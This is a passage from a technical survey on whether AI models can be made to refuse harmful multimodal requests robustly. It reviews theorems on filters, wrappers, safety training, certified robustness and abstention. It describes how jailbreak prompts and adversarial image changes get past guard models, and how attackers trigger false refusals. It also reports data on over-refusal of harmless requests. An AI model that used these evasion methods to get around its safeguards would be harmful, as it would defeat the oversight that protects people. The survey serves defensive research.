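Bhatt and colleagues also scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of text prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were above the threshold. A wrapper that moved inputs met the steepness condition in only one test, and they had designed that wrapper to move inputs almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the score. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Wrappers that moved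 inputs towards safety did much better. One that could move them up to five grid steps left 3 cells unsafe, and one that could move them up to eight left none. Bhatt and colleagues class these wrappers as discontinuous, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that continuity is the property to give up.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with no unsafe region, because the trilemma is about repairing an unsafe model from outside. GPT-5 Mini's highest score in an earlier mapping was 0.5, equal to the threshold, and Bhatt and colleagues accept that their results don't apply in that case.

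### Filters much faster than the model

A discontinuous filter can be complete only if it recognises every harmful input, and the trilemma doesn't address how hard that is. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) use cryptography to study this question in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them at once. Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

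Given that assumption, for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that get harmful output from it, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. If such a filter lets the innocent prompts through, it must also let through nearly all of the harmful ones. The attacker needs no secret arrangement with the model's developer. With such an arrangement, for example a shared key, even filters slower than the model fail.

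The theorem is only that there is a language model for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues design that model for the proof, and it behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts. They argue that a single counterexample is enough because an outside auditor who can't inspect a model's weights needs a filter that works for every possible model. That is a good argument about auditors, and they conclude that auditors should have access to the weights. But a developer who filters its own model needs a filter that works for only that model, which the developer can inspect and retrain.

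The requirement that the filter be "much faster" than the model is also demanding. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^c steps, for some constant c below 1. If c were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that took fewer than about a million. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters and is much smaller than the leading chat models. But a filter with a tenth or a hundredth of the model's computing power is only a constant factor faster, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. It does support the general worry that a filter that uses little computation may miss meaning that a model using more can extract.

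Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, but this one holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies where the harm of an answer is hard to judge, as with a business plan whose effects appear only later. They say that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A weapon recipe is probably closer to the easy case, so the result casts less doubt on refusal than on broader hopes of screening everything an AI system produces.

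The experiments tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse). Llama Guard 2 let 34.37% through and ShieldGemma let 79.49% through. An attack that exploited the gap in computing power raised these rates to as much as 88.06% and 91.98%. These are failures of particular filters, and they would have been possible without the theorem.

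Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* described the work in December 2025 as applying to any filter-based system, present or future. The article explains that the weakness comes from filters having less computing power than the model. It treats any shortfall as enough, but the theorem needs a very large one, as well as a specially built model that the article doesn't mention. The theorem concerns strings of discrete tokens and involves no notion of a small change. A version for pictures seems likely, because a picture file is also a string of bits and photographs vary widely, but it would still need a specially built model and a very large gap in computing power.

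### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Even a filter with unlimited time might face questions that no program can answer. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tries to derive such a limit from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which implies that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev published a journal version in May 2026, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where he works, announced it the following month. According to NIST, the proof implies that there will always be some prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its guardrails.

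The proof involves a hypothetical policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker that verifies proofs of statements about them. For any number n, one such statement about a blocked prompt x is that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless padding. So the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

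A search program can run through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of it has a fixed length. If the rest takes a million bits and n is ten million, the whole program has about 1,000,024 bits. If it output a prompt x, a program much shorter than n bits would have output x, so the statement the checker accepted about x would be false. A reliable checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so the search never ends. The checker therefore accepts no proof of the statement for any blocked prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

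This is a correct use of a known argument, but the unprovable truth is about the lengths of computer programs, not about whether x is harmful or whether the guardrail will catch it. The proof takes x from the set of blocked prompts, which the search program has to be able to list. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and its checker can't prove some facts about how compressible those prompts are. The guardrail still blocks all of them. Vassilev's conclusion that every policy has some adversarial prompt that evades it therefore does not follow.

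Vassilev's version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length, has a further problem. It allows for the case in which short programs can output every blocked prompt, which makes the statement false for all those prompts. The checker then accepts no proof of the statement, and Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem. But a checker isn't weak because it rejects proofs of a false statement. Vassilev also argues informally that human language is ambiguous enough to allow endless ways to disguise a request. This may well be true, and it supports his advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails better than the theorem does.

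*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) starts from decidability, the question of whether any program can sort all cases correctly. Its main result is that whether a perfect guardrail exists depends only on the policy it has to enforce. For some policies, no improvement can make the guard perfect, even if the guard is itself a language model. The paper gives no lower limit above zero on the average error, however, so a guardrail might still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

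Undecidability also requires infinitely many cases. There are only finitely many pictures of a given size, so for a given text, a lookup table could in principle hold the right decision for each picture. The only obstacle is the table's size, and a proof of undecidability wouldn't show whether a much smaller trained network could make the same decisions.

### Safety training and the space of answers

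Wrappers and filters leave the model unchanged. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) study preference-based safety training, which changes the model. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to make the preferred ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version so that it doesn't, for instance, learn to refuse everything.

This argument divides a prompt into a concept, which is the information requested, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. If a harmful concept has n possible answers, the model's response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. Such lists form a simplex, which is a triangle when n is 3. A response counts as a failure if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. By changing the query, the attacker can move the response a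 limited distance across the simplex.

Unlike the other arguments here, this one does rely on limited changes and many dimensions. It moves the expansion argument of Shafahi and colleagues from the space of inputs to the space of answers, and the result has the same form:

chance that the attacker succeeds ≥ 1 − U × (share of the simplex beyond the attacker's reach)

The density cap U now describes the training. It is the highest density of trained models, relative to an even spread over the simplex, anywhere in the part beyond the attacker's reach.

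Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 100 of them harmful, and p is 1%. The harmful answers have a total probability below 1% in only about 10^−64 of the simplex. Su and colleagues approximate this share with a bell curve, which gives 10^−176 here and so overstates the guarantee. A model picked at random from the simplex would almost certainly fail even with no attacker present, but safety training is meant to avoid picking at random. If a training method always put the model beyond the attacker's reach, U would be at least 10^64 and the bound would be zero or less. The theorem is therefore compatible with training that works every time. Su and colleagues allow for this by saying that the theorem holds unless training gathers the models in an extremely safe area.

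Su and colleagues argue that ordinary training penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model, which preserves harmful answers learned earlier, even if their probabilities become very low. They changed the penalty so that, for harmful requests, training compares the model with the starting model's response to a safer version of the request. Across eleven kinds of text prompt, from direct requests to automated attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate on HarmBench from 42.00% to 36.95%. The model's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The improvement is modest, but it shows that the failure rate depends on the training method.

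Su and colleagues also assume, without proof, that some rewording will move the response the stated distance towards harm. With a multimodal model, an attacker can change the image instead of the wording, and experiments can measure how far this moves the response. The white-box attack by Qi and colleagues on LLaVA showed that an attacker could move that model's responses a long way. Experiments are needed to find out whether better training can shorten this distance, because the theorem treats it as fixed.

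## The view that robust refusal is possible in principle

Robust refusal is possible in at least two simple systems. One refuses every request. The other decides from the text alone whether to refuse, and uses the picture only to answer requests it has accepted. No change to the picture can alter either system's decision. The dispute is over whether a system can be robust and still useful.

### Two systems that no picture can fool

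Safety training can accidentally produce a model almost as useless as one that refuses everything. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) trained only the language model inside a multimodal model to unlearn harmful text. They concluded that adding pictures to the training had negligible benefit and that their method preserved the model's normal abilities. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried text unlearning on LLaVA, and the model responded safely to more than 99% of the requests in two harmful test sets. But it scored zero on two tests of general ability, where it mostly repeated itself.

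The text-only system is far more useful. It can refuse any request whose words reveal the harm and still answer ordinary questions about pictures, although an attacker can still manipulate the text. It fails when the same words are harmless with one picture and harmful with another. For example, a user could send "How do I make this?" with a photo of a cake or a photo of a bomb. Because the text is identical, the system must refuse both requests with the same probability, r. Its over-refusal rate on the cake is then r, and its compliance rate on the bomb is 1 − r. These rates always add up to 100%, so no training can lower their sum.

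Several benchmarks now collect such cases. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses one called SIUO, in which the text and the picture are harmless separately but harmful together. It also uses the part of the HoliSafe benchmark that pairs harmless text with harmful pictures.

Older benchmarks hid the problem because their text revealed what was in the pictures. Hu and colleagues ran an automated safety judge over four of these benchmarks. On HarmBench's image tasks, the judge flagged 30.91% of the image-text pairs as harmful, and 30.00% were also flagged on the text alone. The gap was under one percentage point on all four benchmarks, so a system that ignored the pictures would have done almost as well.

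VLSBench has 2,241 pairs with neutral texts, such as a question about getting fast results with "this equipment" next to a picture of drugs and syringes. After safety training on text alone, LLaVA responded safely to 13.99% of them, compared with 35.47% after the best training on pictures and text. For Qwen2-VL, a stronger open model, the figures were 67.42% and 78.39%. These models did receive the pictures, and only their safety training left pictures out. A system that ignored pictures altogether could raise its score only by refusing the same neutral questions about innocent pictures. (VLSBench would not penalise that, since it contains only harmful pairs.)

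An impossibility theorem for refusal therefore has to cover both the rate of answering harmful requests and the rate of refusing harmless ones, for requests whose harm depends on the picture. The sphere and cube theorems come close to this, but they guarantee nothing if the data are localised enough.

### Localised and separated classes

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) formalises this loophole in two theorems. The theorems assume that inputs lie inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, some distance from its edge. A classifier's robust risk is the share of inputs that it gets wrong, either as given or after some change of ℓ2 length at most ε. A class is localised if all but a share δ of it fits into a set with a volume of at most C × exp(−nε), for some constant C. The paper calls this property "concentration", which is easy to confuse with concentration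 of measure, and later work by Pal and colleagues calls it "localization".

The first theorem is that if a classifier has a robust risk of at most δ, at least one class must be localised. If the classes are equally common, every class must be localised, with δ multiplied by the number of classes. The requirement that classes be equally common excludes classifiers that always give the same answer, like the system that refuses everything. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust risk of 5% however the pictures are distributed.

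For the proof, let A be the region that the classifier assigns to some class, and let the core be the points of A that lie at least ε from its edge. No attacker with budget ε can move a core point out of A. Every other point is either outside A already or close enough to the edge for the attacker to push it out. A robust classifier therefore has at least 1 − δ of the class in the core.

The next step bounds the core's volume with the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. For two sets E and F, let E + F be the set of all sums of a point in E and a point in F. The inequality is

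Vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + Vol(F)^(1/n)

Take the core as E and a ball of radius ε as F. A core point plus a change of length ε or less is still in A, so the left side is at most Vol(A)^(1/n). The small ball has ε^n times the volume of the unit ball, and the unit ball contains A, so Vol(F)^(1/n) is at least ε × Vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives

Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)^n × Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) × Vol(A)

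Removing an outer layer 1% of the radius thick from a ball leaves 97% of its volume in three dimensions, but about one part in 10^657 in 150,528 dimensions.

Only a tiny part of the volume is not close to an edge. Pal and colleagues infer that where a robust classifier exists, the inputs must lie in that part. A pessimist infers from the same geometry that nearly all inputs lie close to an edge.

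Localisation alone is not enough, since two classes could be concentrated in the same small set and be impossible to tell apart. The second theorem adds separation. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains all but a share δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of any other class's set. Then there is a classifier with a robust risk of at most δ + γ. It assigns to class k everything within ε of S_k, except points also within ε of another class's set. The distance is 2ε because the other class needs a buffer of ε and the attacker can move the input by another ε. The proof relies only on this separation, not on the sets' volumes. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) extends the second theorem to any measure of distance, including the number of values an attacker alters.

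### Where the sphere bound becomes empty

Pal and colleagues then built an example on the sphere, where the pessimistic theorem is strongest. Class 1 lies in a cap, the region within a distance of 0.1 along the surface from an arbitrary point P, and every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. In many dimensions almost all of the cap's area is near its rim, so equally likely distances make the class extremely dense near the centre, and its density grows without limit toward P. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

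The upper bound U on the density of class 1 is infinite, so the sphere theorem guarantees nothing about that class. Pal and colleagues' classifier draws its boundary at the edge of the spherical cap. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can change its decision on the tenth of class 1 nearest the edge and on practically none of class 2, so the robust risk is about 5%. If class 1 were spread uniformly over the sphere instead, an attacker with the same budget could change the decision on nearly all of it in 150,528 dimensions.

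The edge of the cap is a poor place for the boundary. In that many dimensions, fewer than one in 10^160 members of class 2 lie within 1.5 of P. A boundary 0.8 from P would give both classes a margin of 0.7, more than two-thirds of the sphere's radius.

Harmless pictures don't all cluster around a single point. Another example from Pal and colleagues has much wider classes, set in a cube with sides of length 2. Each class fills a slab that is very thin in one direction and spans the full width of the cube in every other, and the two slabs cross. The robust risk is at most about 2ε, whatever the dimension. The example shows that localised classes can be wide and can even overlap a little, but the bound is only useful for very small budgets, because it reaches 100% at ε = 0.5. On the same scale, changing every value of a picture by a single step out of 255 is a perturbation with an ℓ2 length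 of about 3.

### Human vision as an existence argument

Neither example involves real pictures. For those, Pal and colleagues point to people, who recognise objects well and seem unaffected by small changes to a picture. If human vision is a robust classifier of natural pictures, then the first theorem implies that natural pictures are localised.

People are less robust than this argument suggests. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that image changes designed to fool neural networks also biased the choices of people who had little time to look. The bias was clear only when people answered quickly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that subtle image changes affect people.

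*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports the largest effects. People saw each picture, made up of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal it contained. Random changes of ℓ2 length up to 30 left recognition intact, and changes designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect either. But when changes of length 30 were designed against an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture, and longer or shorter viewing times made little difference. When the changes targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

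A length of 30, spread evenly, changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255. This budget is about two and a half times that of an 8/255 change, which has a length of 12.2. But steering people towards a chosen animal began to work at a length of about 9. These results are also only a lower bound on human vulnerability, because nobody can run a white-box attack on a brain, so Gaziv and colleagues had to use networks as stand-ins for human vision. It typically took about twice as large a change to disrupt people as much as the adversarially trained network. On this evidence, human vision is a good deal more robust than ordinary networks and perhaps twice as robust as that one. This makes it a much weaker existence proof than it would be if people were not fooled at all.

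Some of these changed answers may not be mistakes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people small colour photographs that an attack had altered by up to 8/255 per colour value. They estimated that people agree with the original label about 90% of the time, and attributed the rest to pictures that no longer fit it. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) makes the point with line drawings, which carry meaning even though laying one over a photograph changes it only slightly. A model that sees as people do ought to respond to such changes. An altered picture therefore counts as a successful attack on refusal only if the request is still harmful after the alteration.

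The argument from human vision is also about naming objects. Judging whether a picture turns a question into a harmful request is harder, and nobody seems to have tested how stable people's judgements are when someone deliberately alters the picture.

### Refusing by default

Refusal is easier than classification in one respect. Pal and colleagues' classifier protects every class, but a model that refuses only needs to stop attackers from getting harmful requests answered. An attacker who gets a harmless request refused causes a nuisance rather than harm. Similarly, Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier can avoid the limits in their theorems by labelling only a small part of the cube and answering "don't know" elsewhere, though an attacker can still push pictures into the "don't know" region.

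A model can refuse by default. For a given text, it answers only if the picture is in a set S, which contains nearly all the pictures that make the request harmless. Its over-refusal rate is the share of harmless pictures outside S, and its worst-case compliance rate is the share of harmful pictures within ε of S. A gap of ε between the harmful pictures and S is therefore enough to keep both rates low, half the gap the classifier needed.

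How small does S have to be? Shafahi and colleagues did not ask this about refusal, but a lemma from their proof for the cube gives a limit. The figures below are an original calculation from that lemma and do not appear in their paper. If a set A has volume Φ(α), where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given value, then

volume of A(ε) ≥ Φ(α + √(2π) × ε)

Suppose the answered region fills one millionth of the cube, so that α is −4.75. An ℓ2 budget of 3, equivalent to changing each value by about two steps out of 255, adds 7.52, which brings the total to 2.77. Since Φ(2.77) is 0.997, the attacker can reach the answered region from 99.7% of the cube.

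Running the formula backwards gives the largest answered region that could leave a given part of the cube out of the attacker's reach:

| ℓ2 budget | Steps out of 255 per value | Largest region that could leave half the cube out of reach | Largest region that could leave 99% out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 6 in 1,000 | 7 in 10 million |
| 3 | 2 | 3 in 10^14 | 4 in 10^23 |
| 12.2 | 8 | 1 in 10^205 | 1 in 10^237 |
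| 30 | 20 | 1 in 10^1,230 | 1 in 10^1,307 |

Photographs fit easily into a region that makes up 10^−205 of the cube's volume. An uncompressed picture of this size takes up 150,528 bytes. If a lossless compression program shortens every file in a collection by at least 86 bytes, the collection contains fewer than one in 10^205 of all possible files, because each file needs its own compressed version and there are too few shorter files for a larger collection. Ordinary formats save tens of thousands of bytes on a typical photograph, since neighbouring pixels are so alike. The volume limit therefore does not rule out a model that answers questions about nearly all harmless photographs and refuses the rest of the cube.

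Small volume is necessary but not sufficient, because even a tiny set can be close to every picture. For example, pictures whose first 86 values are exactly zero make up fewer than one in 10^205 of the possible files, but every picture in the cube is within an ℓ2 distance of √86, or 9.3, of one of them. Robust refusal therefore depends on how far the harmful pictures are from S. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two photographs at about 130, more than ten times the budget of 12.2, which is encouraging. But the attacker needs to reach only the nearest harmless picture, which could be much closer, for example if it differs from the harmful one only in the label on a bottle.

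A bigger problem with reading these results as good news about refusal is that attackers need not take their pictures from natural data. Pal and colleagues' robust risk is an average over inputs that follow the data distribution. If the model complies with 1% of harmful pictures after the most effective permitted change, a malicious user can look for a picture in that 1%. The figures for half the cube are no better as a measure of safety, because most of the cube looks like noise and an attacker can start with a picture near the answered region instead of a random one.

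A user who can upload anything is not limited by ε, so the system is safe only if every picture in S makes the request harmless. Refusing by default still helps, because the model refuses strange inputs that nobody thought to include in its training. A set S with no harmful members also exists, at least if people can agree on what counts as harmful, but defining it requires a perfect judge of harm, which is what the developer was trying to build. Honest users also send unusual pictures, such as scans, sketches and damaged photographs, so the developer has to make S broad enough to include them or accept more over-refusal.

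### From existence to a trained model

Pal and colleagues describe their results as "existential". In general, the theorems give no method for finding the robust classifier, and they are compatible with other theorems under which finding one is computationally infeasible. The construction starts from the sets S_k, and nobody has a description of the set of all harmless photographs.

Pal and colleagues built a classifier for the special case in which each class lies near a low-dimensional flat surface through the origin. It was about 97% accurate on handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. Around each input, there was a region in which the classification provably stayed the same, and this region could extend far in some directions. The theory assumes that the training images lie exactly on the flat surfaces, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not have this structure.

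In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to make the idea practical. They object that the localised sets in Pal and colleagues' theorems are only implicit and that their parameters are hard to estimate. Their method fine-tunes a vision encoder until the vectors for each class form a roughly bell-shaped cloud, and assigns each picture to the best-fitting cloud. On CIFAR-10, it was 90.14% accurate on unaltered pictures and had a reported certified accuracy of 40.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

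This is progress towards a usable method, but the guarantee depends on two quantities that are hard to determine. The first is how much the encoder can amplify a small change in the picture, which has been estimated but not proved. The second is how far the distribution of the real vectors is from the ideal bell-shaped distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The certified accuracy can fall by as much as the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 2 would leave no guarantee.

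CIFAR-10 also has ten fixed classes and a correct label for every picture. To use the same construction for refusal, a developer would need a set of harmful pictures and a set of harmless ones for every text a user might send.

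## The view that weaker guarantees are the attainable goal

Some researchers avoid the dispute over perfect refusal by offering weaker guarantees. Each guarantee excludes some inputs or some attackers, and providing it usually requires more computation or makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Protecting only the decision to refuse

A filter for harmful requests, like a model that refuses by default, needs to protect only its refusals against attack. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make the same point about spam filters in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, since spammers try to pass spam off as ordinary mail and never the reverse. They built classifiers with a provable robustness guarantee for only one class, which here would be "refuse".

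The filter computes a score g(x) for each picture x and refuses if the score is above zero. The function g is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl and never dips below any of its tangents. Suppose a picture has a score of 2 and the slope there is 4. Along the tangent, the score falls by at most 4 per unit of distance, so it takes a distance of 2/4 = 0.5 to reach zero. The true score is never below the tangent, so the filter still refuses after any change smaller than 0.5. With many pixel values, the gradient ∇g(x) replaces the slope:

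g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ is less than g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖₂. This ratio is the certified radius, the distance within which the decision provably can't change.

The argument fails for pictures the filter allows. If a picture scores −2, the tangent gives only a lower bound on nearby scores, so a tiny change to the picture may raise its true score above zero.

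Convexity also restricts which pictures the filter can answer. If it answers two photographs, it must answer every blend of the two. To loosen this restriction, Pfrommer and colleagues first pass the picture through a feature map φ. The one they used for colour photographs lists each value's difference from the average colour, together with the absolute size of that difference. If φ stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the certified radius becomes

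g(φ(x)) / (L × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖₂)

For this map, L is at most √2, so a score of 2 and a gradient of 4 give a radius of about 0.35. Even a radius of 0.5 is small, because a change of that size spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each one by a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

A developer can enlarge the radius by adding a constant τ to every score, which effectively lowers the threshold for refusal. With τ = 2, the picture that scored 2 now scores 4, and its radius doubles from 0.5 to 1. But the filter now also refuses every picture that used to score between −2 and 0, including some harmless ones. As τ grows, the radius grows without limit, but the filter eventually refuses everything.

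These certificates hold against white-box attackers who stay within the budget. For a test set of harmful pictures, the share without a certified radius of at least ε is an upper bound on the filter's worst-case compliance rate, whereas attacks give only a lower bound. The certificates are also quick to compute. For small photographs of cats and dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues computed each one in about 2 milliseconds, while randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, needed almost 6 seconds.

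However, the tests involved only pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs or the digits 3 and 8, and harmful pictures are far more varied. Pfrommer and colleagues showed that some convex classifier separates all the cats and dogs in the training set, but without the feature map their own network classified only 73.4% of them correctly. They also proved that a convex boundary can separate any two groups of uniformly random points if there are at least as many dimensions as points. High dimension therefore helps the defender here, though the proof concerns fitting known examples, not recognising new ones.

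Another of their tests, on malware, shows that an attacker can exceed the budget. A certificate can guarantee that the filter still flags a file after an attacker changes up to some number of bytes. But reordering unrelated instructions may change many more bytes without affecting what the program does. Similarly, a user whose photograph of a bomb gets refused can photograph the bomb from another angle, which may change more pixels than a certificate covers.

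### Declining unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee with no perturbation budget at all. Their learner may abstain, which for a chat assistant could mean refusing or passing the request to a person. It first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples of normal data. It then receives a batch of n unlabelled test inputs, any number of which a white-box attacker may have replaced with anything whatever. With high probability, the share of the batch that it misclassifies and the share of normal inputs that it declines are both at most about

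√(2d × log₂(2n) / n)

Here d is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers the learner can choose from. It measures how flexible the family is by the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible pattern of labels.

The learner searches the family for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It declines every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains. The correct classifier is assumed to be in the family, so if h were still wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the correct classifier would meet the search conditions and the search would not have stopped. The learner accepts most normal inputs because they resemble the training data, on which every classifier it finds agrees with h.

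With a VC dimension d of 10 and a million examples, the bound is about 2%. Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions. If d is a million, which is modest for a network, getting the same 2% bound requires about 190 billion labelled examples and an equally large test batch. The guarantee also weakens if no classifier in the family is always correct. When the best one errs on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, so an unavoidable error of 1% could become a combined rate of roughly 10%.

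The batch is essential because otherwise an attacker who found one mistake could repeat it forever, but a chat assistant has to answer requests as they arrive. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could run the method afterwards, perhaps daily, and flag suspicious inputs for inspection, though this would detect an attack without preventing it.

More recent work deals with inputs one at a time. The learner faces a stream of T inputs, some normal and some inserted by an attacker, and isn't told which are which. Every wrong answer counts against it, but abstentions count only on normal inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner who knows the distribution of normal inputs can keep its mistakes below

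d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

with at most 2T/β needless abstentions on average, for any positive β it chooses. With d = 10, a million inputs and β = T, that is about 480 mistakes and two needless abstentions.

However, nobody knows the exact distribution of harmless pictures. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that without this knowledge, mistakes and needless abstentions must add up to the order of √T, even when d is 1. In their proof, an attacker divides the stream into about √T stretches, each with its own source of inputs. One source, picked at random, is the normal one, and the learner can't tell which. An abstention therefore has about a 1/√T chance of being needless, and Edelman and Goel arrange the labels so that a guess is about as likely to be wrong. Whether the learner guesses or abstains, it averages about 1/√T mistakes or needless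 abstentions per input, which adds up to about √T over the whole stream.

Blanchard and colleagues found a learner that does as well as this limit allows, up to a constant factor, against attackers who choose their inputs in advance. For d = 10 and a million inputs, mistakes and needless abstentions would each be on the order of 3,200. That could be acceptable for a spam filter, but even 480 mistakes would be too many if each were a usable weapon recipe. The learner also receives the correct label at least whenever it makes a prediction, while the developer of a chat assistant often never learns whether a request was harmful.

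### What abstention gains, and how attackers can exploit it

Letting a classifier abstain at most doubles the size of the small changes it can withstand. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers a detector that labels unaltered inputs correctly and, for any change up to ε, either labels the altered input correctly or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier that is robust to changes up to ε/2. If the detector rejects an altered input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds, because the original input is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

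The search may take impossibly long, but theorems about every possible classifier still apply to a classifier that relies on it. If the geometry of the data rules out a robust classifier for a budget of 6.1, it also rules out a robust detector for a budget of 12.2. Refusing by default likewise halved the gap that a model needs between harmful and harmless pictures. Tramèr also used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built, which suggests that the attacks in those tests were too weak.

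A more practical objection is that attackers can trigger abstention on purpose. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures so that guard models, a kind of filter, would flag them as unsafe. Across four guard models, their white-box attack succeeded in 70% to 81% of cases with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 76% to 86% with 16/255, even though the attacker didn't know what text users would send with the picture. The guards had flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered pictures. Compressing or blurring the pictures helped only a little. Pictures made for one guard fooled another less than 4% of the time, so keeping the guard's weights secret would have stopped most of these attacks. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already reported similar attacks on text safeguards.

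Systems with guarantees are open to the same kind of abuse as these guards, which had none. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied classifiers that abstain whenever they can't certify a decision. An attacker who could add 1% to the training data reduced the share of certified decisions by up to 95 percentage points on inputs of the attacker's choosing. The certificates remained valid, but something else has to handle the inputs on which the classifier abstains. If human reviewers do this, there have to be enough of them to handle nearly all the traffic.

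Such attacks harm honest users who unknowingly upload a picture that somebody else has altered. Many developers would probably accept that risk for the most dangerous requests, but a guarantee that a model won't comply with harmful requests doesn't guarantee that it won't refuse harmless ones.

### Checking each picture before answering

A developer could also leave the model as it is and test each decision when a request arrives. Marro and Lombardi (2023) study such a check in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. The system runs an attack on every incoming picture, and if any picture within ε would change the model's decision, it flags the input instead of answering.

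No attack within ε can get past this check, however fragile the model is. Suppose the model refuses picture x, and an attacker finds a picture x′ within ε of x that the model would answer. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is also within ε of x′. When the attacker submits x′, the check finds x or another refused picture within ε and flags the request.

Marro and Lombardi mainly compare how hard it is to attack a network and to defend one. Attacking an ordinary network means finding a single change that works. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method of finding one stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Training a robust network means finding weights for which every allowed change fails. Because the search is for weights that must hold up against every change, this problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which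 most theorists believe is harder still. So in the worst case, defending by training is harder than attacking.

The check reverses this asymmetry. The defender now has to do only a single search. An attacker with a budget above ε now faces the "for every" condition, because they must find a picture where the model would answer both it and every neighbour within ε.

The result concerns worst cases, and Marro and Lombardi themselves expect the check to be easy to fool when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε, as it is for a malicious user who can upload any picture.

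The check also takes a great deal of computation. The experiments used about 4,600 small images and networks with 2,000 to 80,000 weights, whereas chat models have many billions. They took about 45,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), and the exact solver still did not determine the distance for 12% of the handwritten digits and 16% of the photographs.

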